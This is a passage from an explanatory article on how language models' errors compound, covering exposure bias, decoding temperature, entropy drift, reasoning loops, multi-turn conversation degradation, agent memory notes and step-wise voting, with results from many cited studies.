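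### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Imitation learning had a remedy for this problem long before chat models. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) and tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, a learner first trains on an expert's actions and then acts for itself. The expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, the learner trains again on the old and new examples together, and the process repeats.

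With DAgger, a car that drifts onto the verge gets examples of how to steer back. The worst case behind the quadratic bound is a learner without such examples. DAgger also avoids the flaw that Ranzato and colleagues found in scheduled sampling, because the expert responds to what the learner actually did.

On-policy distillation applies this idea to language models. A small model, the student, writes a text, and a stronger model, the teacher, gives its probabilities for the next token at every point in that text. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This provides detailed feedback on the student's own mistakes without a human expert. But the teacher's probabilities are based on the same faulty prefix, so if the teacher also tends to build on the mistake, the student may learn to do so more fluently.

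Training on a model's own output can also reduce self-delusion, as Douglas and colleagues found with a padlock game. The lock had 15 switches, and five of them had a new secret setting in every game. A model trained on games by experts who knew the code and always opened the lock, so it predicted that its own guesses would work too. After further training on its own games, with failures marked, a measure of this false expectation fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still had no access to the code.

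Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's output ends up in the web text used for later training with its failures unmarked, the new model will learn the old one's delusions as facts.

### Has someone built the dataset Razied thought impossible?

People don't have to write the corrections, although Razied assumed they would. Ye and colleagues even made useful mistakes with a method that requires no understanding of the problems. Their program took a quantity from a later sentence of a correct solution, inserted it too early as a fake mistake, and followed it with the "go back" token. With a 20% insertion rate, accuracy on the 23-operation problems reached 91%, almost the same as with real mistakes, but with a 50% rate it fell to 61%.

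A small dataset was enough to remove most of the blind spot, at least for the errors that Tsui planted. Training on 5,306 examples shrank it by 76.0%. Two models trained on 600,000 reasoning examples from DeepSeek did not do much better, with a blind spot 84.1% smaller than that of the models they were based on. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a finished dataset, because the model produces new mistakes as it trains and a program checks the answers.

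Razied was right that the mistakes used in training should come from the model itself, as the failures of recorded corrections show. His worry about the many ways a model can go wrong is also still partly justified. The DeepSeek-trained models' training data included hundreds of thousands of examples of reasoning with corrections, yet Yang and colleagues found that when an unrelated question was inserted into the models' reasoning, they often went on to work on that question.

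Automatic checking works best for mathematics and code, where a program can test whether an answer is right. Razied's example was a physics book, in which an explanation can be misleading even if every number is correct. Some of the skill carries over between subjects, as Tsui's mostly non-mathematical examples helped with mathematics. But those examples still had definite answers, which novels and legal arguments rarely have.

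## What does sampling add?

The method for choosing each token from the model's probabilities affects which mistakes enter a text and what goes wrong afterwards. Random draws sometimes produce errors to which the model gave a low probability. Always choosing the most likely token avoids most of these errors, but it can leave the model repeating itself in a loop.

### From a probability to a word

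Suppose a model completing "The capital of Australia is" gives Canberra a probability of 80%, Sydney 15% and Melbourne 5%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here Canberra, while plain sampling picks Melbourne one time in twenty.

The temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, so 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 become 0.64, 0.0225 and 0.0025 before rescaling. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Top-p sampling instead keeps only the smallest group of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p.

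| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 80% | 96.2% | 84.2% | 100% |
| Sydney | 15% | 3.4% | 15.8% | 0% |
| Melbourne | 5% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

Top-p removes Melbourne here but makes Sydney slightly more likely.

Once the model has drawn "Melbourne", the text is the same as if it had given the word a 99% probability. In an output with 100 such choices, at least one 5% token is almost certain to appear at temperature 1, while the chance is about 31% at temperature 0.5. A model could in principle take into account that it has just written an improbable token, since it computed the probability itself. Dinh and colleagues used these low probabilities to find flipped operators in code, but the model they tested mostly continued as if the code were correct.

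### Which mistakes does a low temperature remove?

A low temperature works well against mistakes that differ from one writer to the next. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a chess position and the other 60% split equally among six blunders. A model that imitates these players perfectly finds the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1, 73% of the time at 0.5, and always with greedy decoding. The effect resembles a majority vote among the players. This is how the chess model in *Transcendence* (2024) could outplay the people whose games it learned from.

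By the same arithmetic, lowering the temperature makes a mistake more frequent when most players make it. If 60% of players fall into a trap and 40% avoid it, the model falls into it 60% of the time at temperature 1, 69% at 0.5, and every time with greedy decoding. The most likely move may also be a poor one, even when the model could play better, if the model is predicting a beginner's moves, as Chess-GPT seems to have done after random openings.

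Mistakes that come from missing knowledge are also hard to remove this way, because the right answer may not be the most likely one at any temperature. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) replaced the first wrong fact in each of 111 wrong answers from three chat models. Inserting the correct fact reduced the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%. But inserting a different wrong fact helped about as much, so the truth of the replacement can't explain the improvement. Perhaps any change helped by giving the models a new start from a text that had already turned out badly. When asked for the fact by itself, the models got it right for only 2 of the 111 answers, so in most cases there was no right answer for a better decoding rule to find.

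Self-conditioning doesn't depend on random draws either. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the trends were much the same at temperature zero.

### Do models continue real text better than their own?

If exposure bias does serious harm, a model should write better after real text than after its own, and the difference should grow with length. He and colleagues tested this with a transformer, the design behind today's chat models, which they trained on about 50 million words of Wikipedia. The model received the first 20 words of an article and then a prefix of 20 to 100 words, either from real text or from the model itself. It then wrote 20 more words. They scored these by their overlap with 10,000 real passages and calculated

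ratio = (score after a real prefix) / (score after the model's own prefix).

A ratio of 1 means that the model's own text did not make the continuation worse. The ratios for quality stayed at about 1.00 regardless of prefix length. The ratio for one measure of variety rose slightly, from 1.002 with a 20-word prefix to 1.010 with a 100-word prefix. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters scored the quality of continuations after real text only 0.02 to 0.04 points higher than those after the model's own text.

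Overlap scores don't measure whether a continuation fits the text before it, so He et al. also compared the model's next-word probabilities with the correct ones. Nobody knows the correct probabilities for human writing, so they used a larger model in place of the human author and trained a smaller model on its output. The smaller model's predictions were at most about 3% further off after its own text than after the larger model's, again with no upward trend.

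Damaged text did more harm. Shuffling the words of a real prefix lowered the overlap score by about 6% for a 20-word prefix and 10% for a 100-word prefix. The drop shrank as the model wrote more words after the damaged passage, which He and colleagues call self-recovery. The term means that the text looks like ordinary language again, not that it is true. After a prefix of random words, their model produced a nearly grammatical sentence about a politician who had died of "mild cancer of the left foot".

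An earlier version of the same paper, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), also gave a reason to expect little harm. A model does worse on its own text than on real text only if it tends to write the kind of text it continues badly. Suppose real texts are two letters long, and each letter is equally likely to be A or B. A model starts with A 90% of the time, and its prediction for the second letter is perfect after B but off by 0.4 after A. Its average error is then 0.2 after real first letters and 0.36 after its own. But if the model continues B better, it has probably seen more texts that begin with B, so it should also write B more often. This makes large exposure bias unlikely for typical output, though a rare token could still lead the model into text unlike most of what it was trained on.

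### An opposite result

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. They gave it 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each from Wikipedia and let it continue each one to a length of up to 512 tokens. Their reference for how the text should continue was a copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia. They defined the error at each token as the average of log(o/p), where o is the reference's probability for a next token and p is GPT-2's probability for the same token.

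Let ε be the average error per token on normal prefixes, and R the total error over l tokens when GPT-2 reads its own output. The excess error is then

(R − lε) / (lε).

If the total would be 100 on normal prefixes but is 139 on GPT-2's own, the excess is 39%. The table compares decoding methods, and its last column gives the share of four-token sequences that are repeats. Beam search extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable, while top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens.

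| Decoding method | Excess error | Repeated sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 5 candidates | 70% | 81% |
| Greedy | 61% | 90% |
| Top-p, p = 0.94 | 49% | 22% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 19% |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35% | 17% |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |
| Human text | | 3% |

(The caption of a graph in the paper puts greedy decoding above 70%.)

Arora and colleagues describe the growth of total error as near-quadratic, because the excess percentage rises roughly in proportion to length. If the error rate climbed as fast as the theory allows, the total after 500 tokens would be 500 times what it would be without accumulation, but they measured only 1.25 to 1.7 times.

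Length explains part of the disagreement with He and colleagues, who let the model write at most 100 words before the test. If the excess grows in proportion to length, 39% after 500 tokens means about 8% after 100. He and colleagues found 3% or less, so something else must differ too.

The choice of reference may matter more. Only the reference model had extra training on Wikipedia, so its predictions and GPT-2's may differ more as GPT-2's text moves away from the style of an encyclopedia, even if nothing is wrong with the text. He et al. trained their smaller model on the reference model's output, so the two had the same style. The error scales also differ. He et al. used measures with a fixed maximum, but a log ratio has no upper limit, so a few tokens to which GPT-2 gave almost no probability can add a great deal to the total.

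A low excess error doesn't prove that the text is good either. The error was lowest at temperature 1.2, where the paper's sample describes General Grant's arrest at an invented "Battle of Camp Amish". On a confused passage, both models may spread their probabilities widely and so agree. The quality scores in the comparison measure only repetition and vocabulary, so fluent text scores well even when its content is made up.

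Both experiments used models far weaker than today's. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports a newer, similar measurement on a small image-and-text model trained to copy a larger one. It adds up the differences between the two models' predictions over 1,000 examples with answers of more than 100 tokens, once with real prefixes and once with the small model's own. The gap between the two sums widened with length, but it would widen even if the extra error per token were constant. An extra 0.01 per token makes a gap of 1 after 100 tokens and 2 after 200. The result therefore confirms that the model did worse on its own text, but doesn't show that it got steadily worse.

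### Samples that grow more random

Long samples can also drift in a way that researchers can measure without a second model as a reference. A model's entropy is how unpredictable its own samples are to it, on average. If the model has learned human writing well, its entropy should match how unpredictable human text is to it, on average, and both should stay level from beginning to end. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that entropy instead rose as the output got longer, both for GPT-2 and for an older recurrent network, and that the text gradually lost coherence.

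Larger models have the same problem. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested 19 models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters that had not been trained as chat assistants. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens at temperature 1. As the text got longer, human writing stayed equally predictable to the models or became slightly more so, while their own writing became steadily less predictable to them.

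Size helped little with prose. For the two newer model families, the trend implies that a model ten times as large has a gap about 26% smaller on prose and 55% smaller on code. Cao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which any token that appeared only once in training derails the output. If the frequency of the token at rank i is proportional to 1/iᵅ, the chance of drawing such a token falls with the amount of training data m as

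m^(1/α − 1).

In their code dataset, α was about 1.5, so ten times the data would cut the chance by roughly half. In prose, α was close to 1, and the chance would barely change, because more text always brings in new rare words. Real models don't derail at every rare word, but the same pattern may hold for rare ideas.

Razied's argument that sampled text becomes exponentially improbable assumed that a model's entropy exceeds that of human text. This isn't true in general, but it held for these models at temperature 1. (A model's surprise at human text can't be lower than the entropy of that text, and the models' own entropy was higher still.)

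Lowering the temperature to between 0.8 and 0.95 reduces the entropy, but the adjusted model gives less probability to what people actually write. Training as a chat assistant has a similar effect. In the Qwen2.5 family, it left the largest models with too little entropy instead of too much. This helps to explain how chat models can write long, coherent answers even though the base models they are built on drift. The reduction in entropy also makes the text less varied. Cao and colleagues prove that one could in theory correct the entropy without losing variety, but their procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token.

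### Loops

With too little randomness, the output tends to become repetitive. In an example from Arora and colleagues, GPT-2 used greedy decoding to continue a passage about the American Civil War. It wrote that the British and the Americans broke the blockade on 23 December, then repeated that sentence again and again. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) credits Ari Holtzman and colleagues with bringing this problem to wide attention. It also cites several earlier papers, including one by Xu and colleagues (2022), for the finding that the longer a repetition goes on, the more likely the model is to continue it.

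Loops became less common as chat models improved, but they have returned in thinking models. Pipis and colleagues gave open thinking models AIME problems and counted an answer as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, and a model from the same family with 32 billion parameters looped in 37%. With greedy decoding, another small model looped in 30% of its answers, while the larger model whose reasoning it had learned from looped in only 4%. Models looped more often on harder problems. That small model looped in 51% of its answers to harder problems and 13% of its answers to easy ones.

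Higher temperatures removed most of the loops, and developers often recommend them for this reason. But the small models still wrote much longer answers than the large ones, which suggests that they were wandering.

One cause is that going back is easier to learn than going forward. Suppose that the training examples take the right next step 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time, and that a model can't tell the right step from four others. The model divides the 70% equally among the five, giving each 14%. Returning to the start, at 30%, is then the most likely choice, so greedy decoding picks it every time. Pipis and colleagues trained a small transformer on a maze-like puzzle with these probabilities. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, whereas choosing randomly among the five forward steps would have succeeded in 20%.

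The other cause Pipis and colleagues found is that the model moves forward but keeps making the same mistake. One thinking model was asked to count the eight-digit numbers made from the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. It repeatedly made the same error, reached a contradiction and started again. To study this, they changed their puzzle so that the right behaviour was to try one of five paths at random and return if it was wrong. With greedy decoding, the transformer went down the same path about 12 times on average and solved 44% of the puzzles. With some randomness, it solved about 99%.

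Self-conditioning, in which each choice makes the same choice more likely next time, may not fully explain this. The transformer's second-ranked choice also stayed the same between consecutive visits in 60% of cases, even though greedy decoding never selected it. The text contained no record of that choice, so the preference for it must have come partly from the model's learned probabilities. An output can therefore repeat a mistake without the earlier mistake causing the repetition.

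Self-conditioning does seem to make loops harder to leave. In thinking models, the probabilities look fairly normal when a loop begins, but the repeated text becomes increasingly likely as the loop continues. A few loops in the training data may be enough to produce this. Pipis and colleagues trained a transformer on examples of their puzzle, and one in a thousand was an endless loop between the start and the junction. In an ordinary example, each round trip has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3). After five round trips, Bayes' rule gives a 71% chance that the example is endless, so another return to the start is now about 80% likely instead of 30%. The transformer behaved much like this, and its probability of going back rose towards 1.

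Whether a text leads to a loop depends partly on the model that continues it. Pipis and colleagues took the small model's reasoning from just before a loop and had the larger model continue it, also with greedy decoding. The larger model didn't get stuck and made substantial progress. Better training also stopped the loops in the puzzle with five paths. When the training examples slightly favoured paths that the walker hadn't tried yet, greedy decoding solved every puzzle.

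## What happens in long conversations and agent runs?

In most of the experiments so far, a model read a task and some text it had written or seemed to have written. In a long conversation it also reads the user's replies, and an agent reads results from its tools, such as error messages and web pages. These can expose a mistake the model would have missed, as when a failed test shows that a program is wrong. But if an agent records a customer's request incorrectly in its notes, nothing may ever contradict the note, and the agent may rely on it for hours.

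### When the user explains a task bit by bit

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same 600 tasks both as a single complete instruction and in pieces, with a simulated user revealing at most one piece per message. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. In the pieced version, the user starts by asking how long it will be before Jay is ready, and the melting is last on the list of pieces to reveal.

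Suppose the model answers "three hours" before it is told about the melting. It might then adjust this answer by calculating that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2 hours. But snowballs also melt during the extra time. Jay gains only 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. The first answer wasn't a mistake when the model gave it, but it makes the model more likely to use the wrong method.

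The models also had to write programs, database queries, calls to software tools, captions for tables and summaries of documents. Scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction came in pieces. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 92% to 71% on mathematics and from 93% to 46% on database queries. When all the pieces came together as a list in one message, scores were 95% of those for the original instruction, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Scores also fell in both models that Laban and colleagues tested with instructions split into just two messages.

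They also compared each model's good and bad runs on the same instruction, defining aptitude as the score at the 90th percentile of ten runs and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. On a task marked right or wrong, a model that succeeds in six runs out of ten has full aptitude and the greatest possible unreliability. So the models could still solve most of the tasks, but not consistently. With the temperature set to zero for both the model and the simulated user, GPT-4o's unreliability was still about 30 points, compared with about 3 when it got the whole instruction at once.

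The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, although they could reason again after every message. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. Translation was an exception. Each message added two sentences to translate, and the scores of the two models tested on it hardly changed, probably because a new sentence rarely makes the earlier translations wrong.

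Laban and colleagues give four reasons for the drop. Models answer too early and fill the gaps with assumptions, rely too much on their earlier wrong answers, neglect the middle of the conversation, and write too much. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue instead that models have the ability to do the task but misunderstand what the user wants. These accounts are compatible, because an early answer is a guess about what the user wants, and it does lasting harm only if the model sticks to it.

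### How much harm do the model's own replies do?

One remedy that Laban and colleagues tried also measures how much harm the old conversation does. After revealing the pieces one at a time, the user repeated them all in a final message. The model then had the same list as in a new conversation, but with the old conversation above it. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
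|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| List of all the pieces in a new conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time, then the full list | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece at a time, with all earlier pieces repeated in each message | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |

With the old conversation in view, GPT-4o scored about 14 points lower on the list, and GPT-4o-mini about 18 points lower, even though the longer conversation gave them more chances, because any right answer ended it with full marks. But the old conversation contained the user's messages as well as the model's replies, so the comparison can't show which of them lowered the scores.

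Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, separated the two. They had five models complete the same kind of conversation, then replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had each model write its last reply again.

Newer models still did worse when the instruction came in pieces. The drop was 13.7 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B.

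Blanking the replies raised the average score only from 55.0 to 57.7, about a seventh of the average drop. The gain was small because blanking helped in many cases but hurt in others. On tasks marked right or wrong, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 22 points for calls to software tools but fell by 13 for code, perhaps because the earlier replies contained code the model could still use. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 15 points lower overall without its replies.

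The benefit of replacing replies didn't come from shortening the text. Li and colleagues tested this in 264 of the conversations by repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. Scores rose by 6.8 points with the long replacements and 6.9 with the short ones.

They also blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the version with the whole instruction, and had the model rewrite all of its later replies. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one of the blankings improved the result, and the blanked reply's distance from the end mattered little. But Li and colleagues tried about six replies per conversation, so some improvements were probably luck. They ran 60 of the most effective changes twice more at temperature zero, and only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times. Some of the 303 rescued failures might also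 have come out right on a second try with the original replies.

### Removing replies from real conversations

Few users reveal a task in such small pieces. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* used 350 real conversations from two public collections, each with five to ten exchanges. Four models answered the users' messages with the full history and with four shortened versions of it. GPT-5 compared the answers for quality and for staying on topic. The table shows how many of the four models did better, about as well, or only slightly worse with the shortened history.

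| What the model saw besides the current message | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the user's messages | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The replies in these histories came from the original conversations, so other models had written most or all of them. When the histories instead contained each model's own replies, removing those replies improved the results of GPT-OSS-20B and a small DeepSeek model, but still lowered the quality of answers by Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2.

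Whether a model needs its old replies depends largely on what the user asks next. About 36% of the later messages were new requests that needed nothing from the conversation, and removing the replies made little difference to how well the model answered them. Removing the replies did more harm when the user followed up on something. One user asked for references and then wrote that the second one didn't work, and a model can't identify that reference without its earlier list. On follow-ups, the answers written without earlier replies won only about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2.

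In another conversation, the user first asked for a function that divides the texts in a table into segments. Three messages later, the user asked for a different function, one that takes a single text and splits it for a test. When the model could see the full history, it reused most of its first program and never wrote the new function. It wrote the right function when its earlier replies were replaced with one-sentence summaries. The first program wasn't wrong, so the model was building on its own words but not on a mistake.

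To measure how common such carry-over is, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine 729 replies by GPT-5.2. It flagged 104, or 14.3%, across 59 of the 150 conversations. In 39 replies, GPT-5.2 kept to its earlier content or style despite a new instruction. In 27, it repeated a false fact from an earlier reply.

They then took the 96 replies in the three most common categories and replaced all the earlier replies in those conversations with unrelated text of the same length. The carry-over disappeared in every case. This was almost certain to happen, because a model can't repeat a false fact that is no longer in the conversation, but it does confirm that the flagged material came from the earlier replies. In one of these conversations, GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text as though it had written it.

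### Agents that repeat themselves

An agent can see that an attempt failed and try something else, but it has to interpret the failure correctly, and its own earlier output may mislead it. Sinha and colleagues looked for signs of this in published records of failed runs, which other researchers had annotated with the reasons for failure. The runs came from three benchmarks: ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks in a simulated home described in text; WebShop, a simulated online shop; and GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools.

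They searched for runs in which the agent repeated earlier mistakes until it failed. They estimated that these made up 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA. In one ALFWorld run, an early memory note left out which objects the agent had visited, what it had done there and what it had seen, and so did all of its later notes. A WebShop agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. In some runs, the agent noticed that it had failed but blamed the wrong cause because of something it had written earlier.

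These percentages are rough, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that whether a step was correct is often a matter of judgement. Repetition also doesn't prove that the first mistake caused the later ones. An agent that can't generate a better search may repeat a bad one whatever is in its context, much as the small transformer trained by Pipis and colleagues kept choosing the same wrong path. To test whether the first mistake caused the others, someone would have to correct the early memory note and rerun the rest of the task.

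### Notes that outlast the evidence

Agents on very long runs depend on notes, because their full records become too long to read. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that used such notes to play Pokémon. Its actions stayed in its context for 100 turns, and then a summary replaced them. The agent also kept a list of three main goals and several minor ones. Every turn, it received a screenshot and some data from the game's memory.

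The fresh data should quickly correct a false belief about where the player is standing, but a false goal could last much longer. Suppose a summary says that a guard will open a gate in exchange for an item that doesn't exist in the game. The agent searches a town and finds nothing, but it would also find nothing if the item were in the next town. The record of the search disappears after 100 turns, while the goal stays on the list.

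In Google's setup, a second copy of Gemini criticised the first copy's play every 25 turns and tried to point out false statements. But both copies read the same context, so a false summary could mislead both.

Some benchmarks test whether agents can keep a long task going. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine. Each part of the job is simple, but performance often got worse over long periods. A second version lasts for a simulated year. *AutoVend* (2026), published in October, examines how agents' performance in a vending business changes over time and with the size of the business. It also points out that it is hard to tell from final results why an agent succeeded or failed. An agent could end the year with the same low bank balance because it recorded one delivery incorrectly and relied on that record for months, or because it made many unrelated bad decisions.

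### Deleting, restarting and checking

Deleting failed attempts is the easiest remedy. It usually helped with Adnan and Kuhn's faulty programs, but there the tests showed which programs had failed. Without such a signal, one would also delete useful replies. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, blanking all the replies fixed 50.9% of the failures but made 14.7% of the successes fail. If those rates held elsewhere, routine deletion would raise the overall success rate only where more than about 22% of conversations would otherwise fail.

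*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* describes a classifier that decided for each message whether to show GPT-5.2 its earlier replies. It kept over 99% of the performance of the full history while using 87% of the text, a modest reduction. The classifier was not very good at predicting which version GPT-5 would prefer.

An agent can also drop old turns automatically. When Sinha and colleagues showed Gemma3 12B only the most recent turns of the running-total task, it stayed accurate for longer, and the fewer turns it saw, the better it did. Dropping turns suits this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. An agent that has to remember an instruction from the first turn would lose it. The improvement may also come partly from the shorter text, since long histories made the smaller models less accurate even when the histories contained no mistakes.

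Laban and colleagues advise users who restart a conversation to first ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into the new conversation. This takes one extra request. The gain could be large, since GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the pieces of an instruction as a list in a new conversation and 59.1 when it received them one at a time. However, the researchers had prepared that list from the original instruction. A summary by the model might leave out a requirement, or present one of the model's own assumptions as something the user said. Summarising only the user's messages, or copying them unchanged, is therefore safer.

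Outside feedback has the advantage of not relying on the model to judge its own work. In Tang's chess test, feedback from a chess engine nearly doubled the share of positions in which RedPajama found a valid move. But building a reliable checker can take more work than doing the task. Feedback also works well with deletion, because a check that shows which attempts failed makes it possible to delete only those and leave the successful ones intact.

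### Voting on a million small steps

The remedy that uses the most computation is to divide a task into tiny steps and have the model do each step several times. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. Models that try to solve the whole puzzle by themselves usually manage five or six disks. With more disks, their success rate falls to zero.

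In the system by Meyerson and colleagues, each request to the model covers a single move. The model receives only what it needs for that move rather than a long history, so earlier failed answers can't influence it. It returns the move and the new position. The system repeats the request until one answer has k more votes than any other, then passes the winning position to the next step.

Let p be the chance that a single answer is right. In the worst case, all the wrong answers are the same, so they don't split the vote. The right answer then wins with probability

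pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The table applies this formula to the puzzle with twenty disks, for a model that gets 99% of moves right.

| Lead needed (k) | Chance that a wrong move wins | Chance of a perfect solution | Average answers per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically none | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically none | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

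LeCun's formula still applies, but each extra vote in the required lead makes the error rate about 99 times smaller and requires only about one more answer per move. Even with a 10% error rate, a lead of eight votes would give a 98% chance of a perfect solution, with about ten answers per move. Meyerson and colleagues completed a task of more than a million steps without a mistake, and found that relatively small models without reasoning training were good enough.

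This only works if the steps are small. If the model wrote 500 moves at a time with a 1% chance of error on each move, only about one attempt in 150 would be entirely right, so the system would need hundreds of attempts before two agreed on the right answer.

The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent and that every move is equally hard. Suppose instead that the model is always right on 99% of positions and always wrong on the other 1%. Its average error rate is still 1%, but asking again produces the same wrong answer, so the run would fail after about 100 moves however many votes it used. Voting can even make an error more likely. If the model chooses a particular wrong move 60% of the time, and a move needs a lead of four votes to win, the wrong move wins 84% of the time. In a million-step run, one such position would probably ruin the solution.

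To reduce such shared errors, Meyerson and colleagues discard answers that show signs of trouble, such as a wrong format, because a model that gets the format wrong may also have reasoned badly. This can't catch a misunderstanding that produces answers without such signs. Their method also requires someone to divide the task into steps beforehand. The Towers of Hanoi is unusually easy to divide this way because the positions of the disks are a short, complete record of everything that has happened, while a half-finished legal case or a large program has no such record.

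On the running total, by contrast, Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped only slightly. This may be because every voter read the same history, including its mistakes, which would make their errors similar. In the Towers of Hanoi, the voters saw only what they needed for the current move. Repeating the vote but showing the voters only the latest total and the new word would test whether the shared history was the problem.
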